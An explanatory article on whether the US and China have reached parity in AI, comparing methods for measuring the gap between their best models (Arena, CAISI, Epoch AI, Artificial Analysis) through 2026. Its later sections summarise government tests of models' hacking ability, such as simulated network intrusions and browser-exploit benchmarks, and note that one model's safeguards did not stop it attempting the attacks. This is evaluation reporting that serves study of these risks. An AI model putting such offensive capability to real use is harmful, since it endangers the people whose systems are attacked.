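# Parity between states in artificial intelligence and what it means for strategic competition

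## What it means for states to be peers in AI

States have parity in artificial intelligence (AI) when no country has a lead large enough to change what its rivals can do or must concede. During the Cold War, strategists used the word "parity" for the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. In AI, it refers to the balance between the United States and China, which build the strongest models. Until the middle of 2026, most of the debate was about how far ahead the United States was.

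On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. The next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened with "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." On 18 July Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The usual estimate had put Chinese models six to eight months behind. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes Fedasiuk's view that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) places this at the end of a longer decline in the American lead, which some experts put at three years or more in late 2022. By early 2025, when the Chinese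 company DeepSeek released its R1 model, estimates were in months.

Both statements were narrower than their headlines. Axios wrote that K3 had caught up with models that had been the American state of the art some weeks earlier, and that systems then in development could reopen some of the gap. In the ranking that Shen cites, K3 still came behind the newest models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. So even those who announced parity meant that China trailed by very little.

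Others thought it trailed by more than that. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that China was using every available means to stay six to eight months behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), from the British and American government bodies that test AI models, reported that K3 was "significantly below" the newest models at hacking. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated a lag of about five months in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, took a middle position of perhaps three to five months. The Chinese state press claimed less than Axios had. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of around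 3 percent, the smallest on record.

ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story from September, reports that K3 fell from third place to ninth in the ranking within two months as American companies released new models.

Some of this is disagreement about facts. A good deal of it comes from people using the same few words for different things.

The *frontier* is the highest capability that any AI model has reached at a given date, and a frontier model is one at or close to that level. A country's own frontier is the level of its best model. Testers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as fixing software bugs or answering exam questions. *Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI models, supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado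 Policy Accelerator, told a congressional hearing that compute was "the single most important input to winning", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot put online on 27 July. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, compares a closed model to a meal in a restaurant and an open one to being handed the recipe. The comparison slightly overstates what most open-weight models provide, since a company can publish the parameters but withhold the training data. Users can then modify the model but don't have everything that went into making it. K3 is free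 to download, but it is too large for an ordinary computer, as McGuire pointed out to Froman, and needs advanced chips, almost all of which American firms make.

### Parity in models, in resources and in use

States can have parity in models, meaning that their best ones are about equally capable; in resources, chiefly the chips, electricity, money and skilled people needed to build and run models; or in use, meaning what their companies, ministries and armed forces do with them. A country can therefore have an excellent model but depend on a rival for the resources to run it.

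Suppose two countries have models that score the same on every benchmark. The first has enough chips to run a million copies at once, and the second has enough for a hundred thousand. Half of the first country's firms have reorganised their work around the model, compared with one in twenty of the second's. The two countries are peers in models but not in computing capacity or adoption. If both governments used all their copies to search software for security holes, the first would get through ten times as much code in a day. scaling01 argues that in an all-out contest it would matter whether a country had a million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips or only the older Hopper generation, because chips determine how many copies can run and how fast.

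The United States and China are harder to compare than the countries in the example. McGuire thinks K3 made China *more* reliant on American technology, because the White House says Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand. China has the advantage in electricity, since Edelman told Brookings that its grid has more spare capacity, with more on the way. Edelman and his colleague Kyle Chan both say Chinese policy puts integrating AI into factories, hospitals and government offices ahead of having the best model. Edelman holds that power comes from this diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an armed force after its invention. On this view, even the best model adds little to a country's power if it stays in a laboratory.

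This reading resolves part of the July dispute. Fedasiuk's title claimed parity "in frontier AI", which concerns models, while much of McGuire's reply concerned chips, so both could be right on those points. The same split had appeared a month earlier in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), which described a quarrel in Washington over how quickly China was catching up and weighed its benchmark gains against the objection that it had not solved its problems with compute. There is still a real disagreement over whether the gap between the models themselves is weeks or half a year, and it involves a second ambiguity.

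### Months and distance

People usually state the gap as a lead in time, which can mean either of two things that scaling01 distinguishes. The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The *forward-looking lag* is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Most published figures are backward-looking, because the forward-looking lag has to be forecast.

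The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only when both sides improve at the same pace. Suppose the leader is ahead by *D* points on some scale of capability and gains *r* points a year, while the follower gains *s*. If both rates are constant, the backward-looking lag (the time since the leader was at the follower's current level) is *D/r* years, and the forward-looking lag (the time until the follower reaches the leader's current level) is *D/s* years. For example, if the gap is 7 points and the leader gains 14 a year while the follower gains 10.5, the follower is six months behind looking back and eight months behind looking forward.

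For Kimi K3, scaling01 put the backward-looking lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 also projected that the trend for Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest Anthropic model in the comparison, in March 2027. scaling01 calls that a lag of eleven months, counting from Mythos Preview's release in April 2026, but it is a little under eight months from K3's release in July. Even the shorter figure already looks too long. By scaling01's own estimate, Mythos Preview is about level with a later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored above Fable 5 when its weights were released on 4 November. The two analysts use different indexes, so this does not clearly refute the forecast, but it does show that forward-looking lags are weak evidence.

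A backward-looking lag grows each day until the trailing side releases a better model. On the day K3.1 Pro's weights came out, Raschka found it 64 days behind the first public American model to have reached its score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better Chinese open-weight release. An observer who checks just after a Chinese launch will therefore see a smaller gap than one who checks just before. Raschka also counts only models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American laboratory holds back its best model, the measured gap is smaller than the real one, and if a Chinese laboratory does so, it is larger.

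A lead in capability is the size of the difference on a given date, measured in points on a benchmark or in the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. The same lead in months can mean very different leads in capability, because the frontier does not rise at a constant speed. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year on this index since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023. Seven months corresponds to three and a half points at the slower rate and about eight at the faster one.

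The difference in capability that each month of lag represents has recently changed again. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of only four months, but Epoch AI puts that gap at 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Although this compares open and closed models rather than countries, it shows that a four-month lag in 2026 represented as much progress as seven months on the longer trend.

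The gap between countries also shows in the length of tasks their AI models can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR earlier estimated that this length doubled every seven months, so a country seven months behind could give its models tasks half as long as the leader could. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's 2026 update, puts the newer pace at tenfold a year. At that pace, a country seven months behind could give its models tasks about a quarter as long.

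A follower can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in what its models can do widens, or fall more months behind while a slowing frontier makes that gap trivial. China Daily's 3 percent and Raschka's 93 days measure different quantities, and converting one into the other requires knowing how fast the frontier was moving on the test in question. Neither figure establishes parity in the sense that matters between states, which depends on whether the difference includes something a rival would fear or pay for, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks.

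### What is at stake, and whether it is a race

Governments care because a lead may give them leverage or time. The leverage could be military. In June 2026 John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, likened AI to "digital nuclear weapons". It could also be economic, if other countries depend on the leader's technology. Fedasiuk told The Washington Post that the question was which country "provides the digital lifeblood of the global economy", and Edelman reports that Europeans at the Munich Security Conference worried that Washington might one day cut companies off from the American models they had built on. McGuire argues that a longer lead would give the United States time to regulate. While China is close behind, he says, no American president can easily impose safety rules that would slow American laboratories, and China will cut corners because it believes it can catch up.

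People tend to describe all of this as a race. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and Alperovitch told Congress, "we are in a race". Several people who study the competition reject the word. Chan told Brookings that it "flattens everything". Edelman thinks that in the United States it is largely used to justify, after the fact, policies that have other motives, though he finds it more deeply rooted in Chinese policy and grants that some people on both sides sincerely believe in it. Even Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's strategy paper *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, calls "race" an "especially inapt metaphor" in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* and says he doesn't love the paper's title. He compares the two countries to ships sailing for a coast that neither has seen, because nobody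 knows where the finish line in AI is, whereas the space race had one on the Moon.

What it means to be peers in AI depends largely on whether the race has a finish line. The usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any cognitive task that a human can. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the Biden administration's chip restrictions to the belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. If so, a lead of a few weeks at the right moment would be worth almost anything, and only parity in models would count. But according to an essay from the Lowy Institute, unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States could not keep a monopoly on AGI, just as it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. Without a finish line, a lead of a few weeks matters less, and how each country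 uses AI over many years matters more.

The critics also say that the two governments want different things. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Beijing aims to use AI to strengthen many industries and services rather than to reach AGI. That part of their case is harder to defend now that a Chinese company has trained Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model in the world, which is close to the American frontier. The government may not share the company's ambitions, and Chan had acknowledged that some Chinese founders talk about AGI. But if the Chinese leadership came to share the founders' view, the two countries would be racing toward the same goal, and Ball expects that world to be much more dangerous than the present one.

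## How the gap between two countries' best models is measured

Testers can compare two models by asking people which model's answers they prefer, or by giving both the same tasks and counting successes. Either method produces a score, but converting a difference in scores into a lag in months requires further assumptions. Different methods and assumptions can produce very different results. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was ahead of every American model in one ranking and eleven months behind in one projection.

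### Arena and the 2.7 percent

Arena is a website where anyone can type a request, read the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It converts thousands of such votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If a model is *d* points ahead, its predicted share of the votes is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

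With equal ratings the share is 50%. A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, or 91%.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives Arena scores of 1,503 for the top American model in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 1,464 for the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. This 39-point gap means that Arena's users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

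Stanford HAI expresses the same difference as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464, and concludes that the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed". Such percentages make sense for quantities with a true zero, such as weight or distance. Arena's scale has no true zero, because its formula uses only the differences between ratings. Subtracting 1,000 points from every rating would change the gap to 8.4%, and adding 1,000 would change it to 1.6%, but in both cases users would still prefer Opus 4.6 in 56% of comparisons.

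The 56% measures voters' preferences. When both models can do what the user asks, the vote may depend on tone or layout, and a large advantage in a skill that few voters ask for will barely affect the result. Stanford HAI lists known biases toward answers of a certain length, style or position on the screen. It also cites Singh and colleagues, who argue that companies can privately test several versions of a model on Arena, and who found that training on Arena's data raises scores on similar tests.

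Arena also ranks models separately for different kinds of request, and the leader varies. In July, Axios reported that Kimi K3 had passed Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the general text ranking. In the ranking for front-end code, which produces the visible part of websites, the consultancy Counterpoint Research (2026) found K3 in first place with 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631. By the formula, users would prefer K3's web pages to Fable 5's 57% of the time. This Chinese lead is slightly larger than the American lead in March.

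### Item response theory and CAISI's eight months

Tasks with a right answer remove the question of taste, but the percentage that a model gets right depends on how hard the tasks are. Examiners have long had the same trouble with students who sit different papers. Their solution, *item response theory*, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is

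*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ, succeeds half the time. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. Arena's formula describes the same curve, with a second model's ability in place of the task's difficulty.

The tester estimates the models' abilities (θ) and the tasks' difficulties (δ) from a table of which model solved which task. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the table. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability.

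The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), used this method in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI weighted the fields equally and scaled the scores so that each 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800.

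The difference of 460 points is 2.3 times 200, so it multiplies the odds of success by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, a success rate of 93%. On a harder task that DeepSeek V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 60% of the time. On an easier task that DeepSeek V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would reach 99%. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the first task and 9 on the last, so a gap in raw percentages is difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the test was.

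To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It keeps only the models that beat every earlier model from their own country, fits one straight line to the American models and another to the Chinese ones, and measures how far apart in time the lines are. The result was roughly eight months. A simpler check gives a similar answer, since DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier, in August 2025.

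CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points either way for both scores. American models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month, so 28 points correspond to about two weeks of progress. This margin covers only uncertainty about how well the models do on these particular benchmarks. The larger problem is that a different set of benchmarks might have given a different lag.

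### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index rests on the same theory with one addition. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, meaning how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. CAISI applies its formula to single questions, whereas Epoch AI applies this one to a model's overall score on each benchmark.

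The WeirdML and ARC-AGI benchmarks have the same difficulty, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. For a model's score to go from 20% to 80%, its index has to rise by about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. In the index scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, GPT-5.5 has 158.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 149.2. On a test where DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 50%, GPT-5.5's 9.4-point lead would give it about 88% if the test were as steep as ARC-AGI, but about 68% if it were as flat as WeirdML.

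The index has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and says in its *FAQ* that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which set out the original method, shows why. Adding a constant to all capabilities and difficulties leaves every predicted score unchanged, as does multiplying them all by a constant and shrinking the slopes to match. Differences can be compared with one another, but it is meaningless to say that one model is 6% more capable than another.

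An ordinary average requires choosing the tests and their weights, and every model has to take all of them. Ten extra points on an easy test count as much as ten on a hard one with the same weight. Epoch AI also chooses its benchmarks, 41 of them according to its *Overview*, but it infers their difficulty from the results. If models that do well elsewhere fail a test, the test must be hard, and success on it raises a model's score more. Two models can be compared without having taken any of the same tests, as long as other models' results connect the tests they took. Epoch AI can therefore put models from 2023 and 2026 on one scale, although no single benchmark is useful for both.

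A general index assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" but assume it for simplicity. They found that Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's did the reverse. If Chinese companies concentrate on coding, for example, a general index will understate how close they are in coding and overstate it in other areas.

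Epoch AI converts points into months by a different rule from CAISI's. It takes the best Chinese model on a given day and counts back to the last day on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Small details can change the result by months, as DeepSeek V4 shows. Its score is within a point of GPT-5's, so the lag is counted from October 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-5 at the top with GPT-5 Pro, and comes to six and a half months. Counting from GPT-5's release, as in CAISI's comparison, gives eight and a half. GPT-5 Pro scores 1.05 points above DeepSeek V4. If the difference had been 1.00, the two would have counted as equal and the lag would have been just over five months.

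DeepSeek V4 may not have been China's best model. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which two other Chinese companies had released earlier that April, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's scale, though by less than the margin of error. The finding of an eight-month lag was about DeepSeek, and headlines applying it to China as a whole are right only if no other Chinese company had a better model.

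### Kimi K3 on two indexes

scaling01's analysis of Kimi K3 contains six different lags for what is essentially the same gap. Some come from Epoch AI's index and some from that of Artificial Analysis, a company that combines benchmarks using weights it has chosen. For each index, scaling01 first found the American frontier models just below and just above K3 and counted the months since their release. The alternative was to fit a trend to each country's frontier models and measure the time between the two trends, which smooths out accidents of release dates but can hide a sudden jump.

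| Index | How scaling01 measured the lag | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Looking back, neighbouring models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | Looking back, trends | 2.9 |
| Epoch | Looking back, neighbouring models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch | Looking back, trends | 6.1 |
| Epoch | Looking forward to Mythos Preview, on Moonshot's own trend | 8.6 |
| Epoch | Looking forward to Mythos Preview, on the trend for all of China | 11 |

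The central estimate of China's lag is about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with five months on Epoch AI's, largely because the two indexes test different things. Short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is good at them. The Epoch index gives more weight to skills such as advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch AI's for general capability. That seems right, but a firm choosing a coding assistant should therefore look at the shorter lag. scaling01's trends have China overtaking the United States in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but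 never on Epoch AI's.

Before Epoch AI had published a score for K3, scaling01 calculated one of 155.5 from early results, while a conversion from the Artificial Analysis score gave 158.3. Epoch AI's September data lists 157.3, between those two figures. That score is still between those of the same two American models, so the estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months stands. The margin of error is wide, however. Even if the American scores were known exactly, K3 would have been about seven months behind at the bottom of its 90% range and a little under four months behind at the top.

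The forward-looking figures are larger partly because they concern a different American model. K3 was far below Claude Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview played no part in the backward-looking estimate. Even if Mythos Preview had been twice as capable, K3 would still have been about five months behind on that measure. The backward-looking lag therefore does not change when the leader pulls further ahead. Measuring that change requires forecasting the follower's progress or comparing the models' scores.

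The eleven-month estimate has a range of 8.7 to 14.4 months, even with Mythos Preview's estimated score held fixed. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of the model since 24 February, and counting from that date instead of its release would add six weeks to the estimate.

### Public questions, private questions and the choice of tests

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap came from a different set of benchmarks, some of which were not public.

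Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Developers can also train on similar problems, whether or not they mean to game the test. Private questions are harder to prepare for. On CAISI's two software benchmarks, the gap was wider on the private one. GPT-5.5 scored 81% and DeepSeek V4 scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of bugs from real projects. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 78% and 44%. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a problem were therefore 1.5 times DeepSeek V4's on the public test and 4.5 times on the private one.

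The pattern recurred in July. The Chinese company Z.ai rated its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. These results don't prove that either company trained on test questions, because the Chinese models may simply be worse at rewriting a whole program, which is a different job from fixing a bug. A tester would need public and private versions of the same test to separate the two explanations.

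Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and that none tested hacking, chemistry, very long documents or serious mathematics. The results supported a claim that K3 was about level in coding, but not that it was better overall.

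American companies, like Chinese ones, tend to report higher scores than independent testers find. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, and the difference between American and Chinese companies was not statistically significant. Comparing two developers' claims may therefore be roughly fair, since both are inflated, but comparing a Chinese company's claim with an independent test of an American model is not, because five points can be more than the whole gap. SPAR put that gap at 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the metric.

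Some benchmarks have become too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on a set of high-school competition problems and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, though Mythos Preview was far stronger at hacking and software. When scores are this high, a few mistakes decide the order, and so can the wording of the prompt. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a special prompt from Z.ai. Invalid questions also make scores less reliable. Stanford HAI cites a review that found 2% of questions were invalid on one widely used mathematics benchmark and 42% on another. Averaging in several such tests will make the two countries look nearly level, regardless of how their models perform on harder work.

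The measured gap also depends on how many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, a tester allows. In agentic tests, a model that uses more tokens can try more approaches. CAISI capped its agentic tests at half a million or a million tokens, counting those the model writes more heavily than those it reads. It suspects that such limits are one reason its SWE-Bench Verified scores are lower than other testers'. A cap in dollars instead of tokens would probably have helped DeepSeek V4, which was cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability. K3, however, needs more reasoning than American models to reach an answer, and scaling01 argues that an index that leaves this out makes the gap look too small.

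### A tester that belongs to one side

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also administers the controls on chip exports to China, so it works for a government with an interest in the result. The scores in its DeepSeek evaluation give its critics some support. GPT-5.5 led by an average of only four percentage points on six of the nine benchmarks, but by 35 on the other three, which were PortBench, the hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond and the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. CAISI had built two of these tests. Together, the three would carry half the total weight if CAISI applied its weighting rule to the nine benchmarks alone, because the rule gives each field equal weight and CAISI had only one current test for hacking and one for reasoning.

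CAISI replies that it committed to the set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. If so, it cannot have run many tests and kept only those on which DeepSeek did badly. But the set could still have been unfair, since a tester can often guess which tasks will suit which models. By July CAISI had also changed the set, dropping abstract reasoning and adding ExploitBench, a test of attacks on browser software, so the lags it reported for DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 are not strictly comparable.

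CAISI took other precautions that favour the Chinese models. It ran DeepSeek V4 on its own servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check the setup. In the July evaluation it favoured the American models by switching off the outer layer of safeguards that makes them refuse some requests. That is reasonable for measuring what a country's models can do, but the scores may be higher than an ordinary customer could get. UK AISI and CAISI did the same in their joint tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability, and warned that K3's overall score there rested on a single benchmark.

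Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench because CAISI keeps the questions secret to prevent contamination. The best available check is Epoch AI, which uses different benchmarks and is not backed by a government. Its index scores DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0, and CAISI also found the two models comparable. Epoch AI describes the index as an independent product, but Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind it, and some Google DeepMind researchers helped write that paper. The agreement between Epoch AI and CAISI makes it unlikely that CAISI invented DeepSeek V4's weakness. The size of the gap in months is still uncertain, because Epoch AI's rule gives two months less than CAISI's for the same pair of models.

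## What the measurements have shown since DeepSeek R1

Epoch AI's index is the longest continuous record of the gap. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months, with a range of four to 14 months up to the end of 2025.

In China Daily, Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, puts the gap at two to three years before DeepSeek emerged and two to three months after its breakthrough. That is a much steeper change, and both figures fall outside Epoch AI's range.

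### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released eleven days later, scored 141.0, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's larger o3 reached 146.8 in April, while DeepSeek's May update of R1 reached 141.8.

The gap narrowed to about two points in July, when Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 and the best American model was xAI's Grok 4. Chinese companies released several more strong models that year, including Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2, but they all scored about the same as Qwen3. In November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, widening the American lead to almost nine points.

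Evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025, differed widely. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally* (2025) reported that Artificial Analysis had placed it second in the world, just behind GPT-5. CAISI tested it the same month and called it the most capable Chinese model, but found it weaker than GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4 at agentic hacking and software work. On Epoch AI's index, it scored below o3, which was then almost seven months old.

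CAISI's scores may explain both verdicts. K2 Thinking correctly answered 89.3% of the questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 89.8% for GPT-5. K2 Thinking was slightly ahead on competition mathematics problems. But it solved only 40% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. R1 had solved 17% of the same challenges, so Chinese models had improved a great deal in ten months but were still far behind. A ranking based on exam questions would not have shown most of the gap between K2 Thinking and GPT-5.

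### From Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2

Moonshot released its next important model, Kimi K2.6, on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. The first American model to score higher, Gemini 3 Pro, had come out five months earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) gave it 54 points, against 57 each for the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Three days after K2.6's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which Epoch AI scored at 159.4, almost eight points higher. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro dates from the same few weeks.

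Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, then six months old, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, then a little over four months old. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a similar lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, where GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

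The lag in hacking had shortened, but it now spanned an unusually large jump in capability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that two American models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest improvements the institute has seen in long hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 had caught up with a model from just before that jump. When CAISI ran ExploitBench, the browser-attack test, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Mythos Preview, only about two months older, scored 57%.

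ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, that Chinese models were 9% behind in May and 6% behind in June, after a year in which the gap averaged 10% to 15%. The figures appear to come from LiveBench, a public ranking of language models in which Chinese models took two places in June. The 3% gap that China Daily reported in October is probably from the same series, because the newspaper also gives 9% for May. China Daily attributes the latest fall to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September.

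By October the gap on this series had almost disappeared. But when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder index later that month, an updated version of the same DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, scored 32 and the leading American model scored 58. On one of the new tests, a set of scientific research tasks, V4.1 Flash solved 13% and the best American model 63%. The 3% gap therefore applies to one set of questions and does not measure the general distance between the two countries' best models.

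### Kimi K3 and the joint hacking tests

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it within three points of Claude Fable 5, then the top model on its index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model an Elo rating of 1,543 on AA-Briefcase, a private benchmark of office work in which models produce spreadsheets and other documents from thousands of source files. Only Fable 5 rated higher, at 1,574, which means it would win about 54% of comparisons with K3.

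UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3's hacking ability on 23 July and updated it in August. They gave K3 two main tests.

One test was The Last Ones, a simulated break-in to a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to one part of the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

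A fairly small difference in reliability can produce a gap of this size, because the steps build on one another. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had to get each one right to continue, a model that succeeded at 93% of steps would finish the attack about 10% of the time (0.93^32 ≈ 0.10). One that succeeded at 98.7% would finish about 66% of the time. Two models that look nearly equal on short tasks can therefore differ greatly on long ones.

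The other test was ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to build an attack and earns credit for every stage it reaches. The early stages include crashing the program, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%. But it achieved arbitrary code execution for none of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it for 20 on average.

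K3 failed all 41 tasks, but its true success rate may not be zero. A model with a 7% chance of success on each task would still fail all of them about one time in twenty. K3's true rate is very unlikely to be near the 49% of the best models, though. Its overall score of 32% also overstates its ability to take over a machine, because all of its credit came from earlier stages.

K3 led the ranking for front-end code at about the same time, so there can be parity in one kind of software work and a large gap in another. The ranking is based on users' votes on web pages, which K3 can build in one go. Breaking into a browser requires a long series of precise steps, and a nearly correct attack may achieve nothing.

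The tests have limits beyond the small number of benchmarks. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would trigger alarms and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. K3's one complete success therefore shows that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but not that it could break into a well-defended one. These simplifications applied to every model, so they affect the comparison between countries less than they affect the absolute results. K3's safeguards did not stop it attempting the attacks.

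### Kimi K3.1 Pro on two versions of an index

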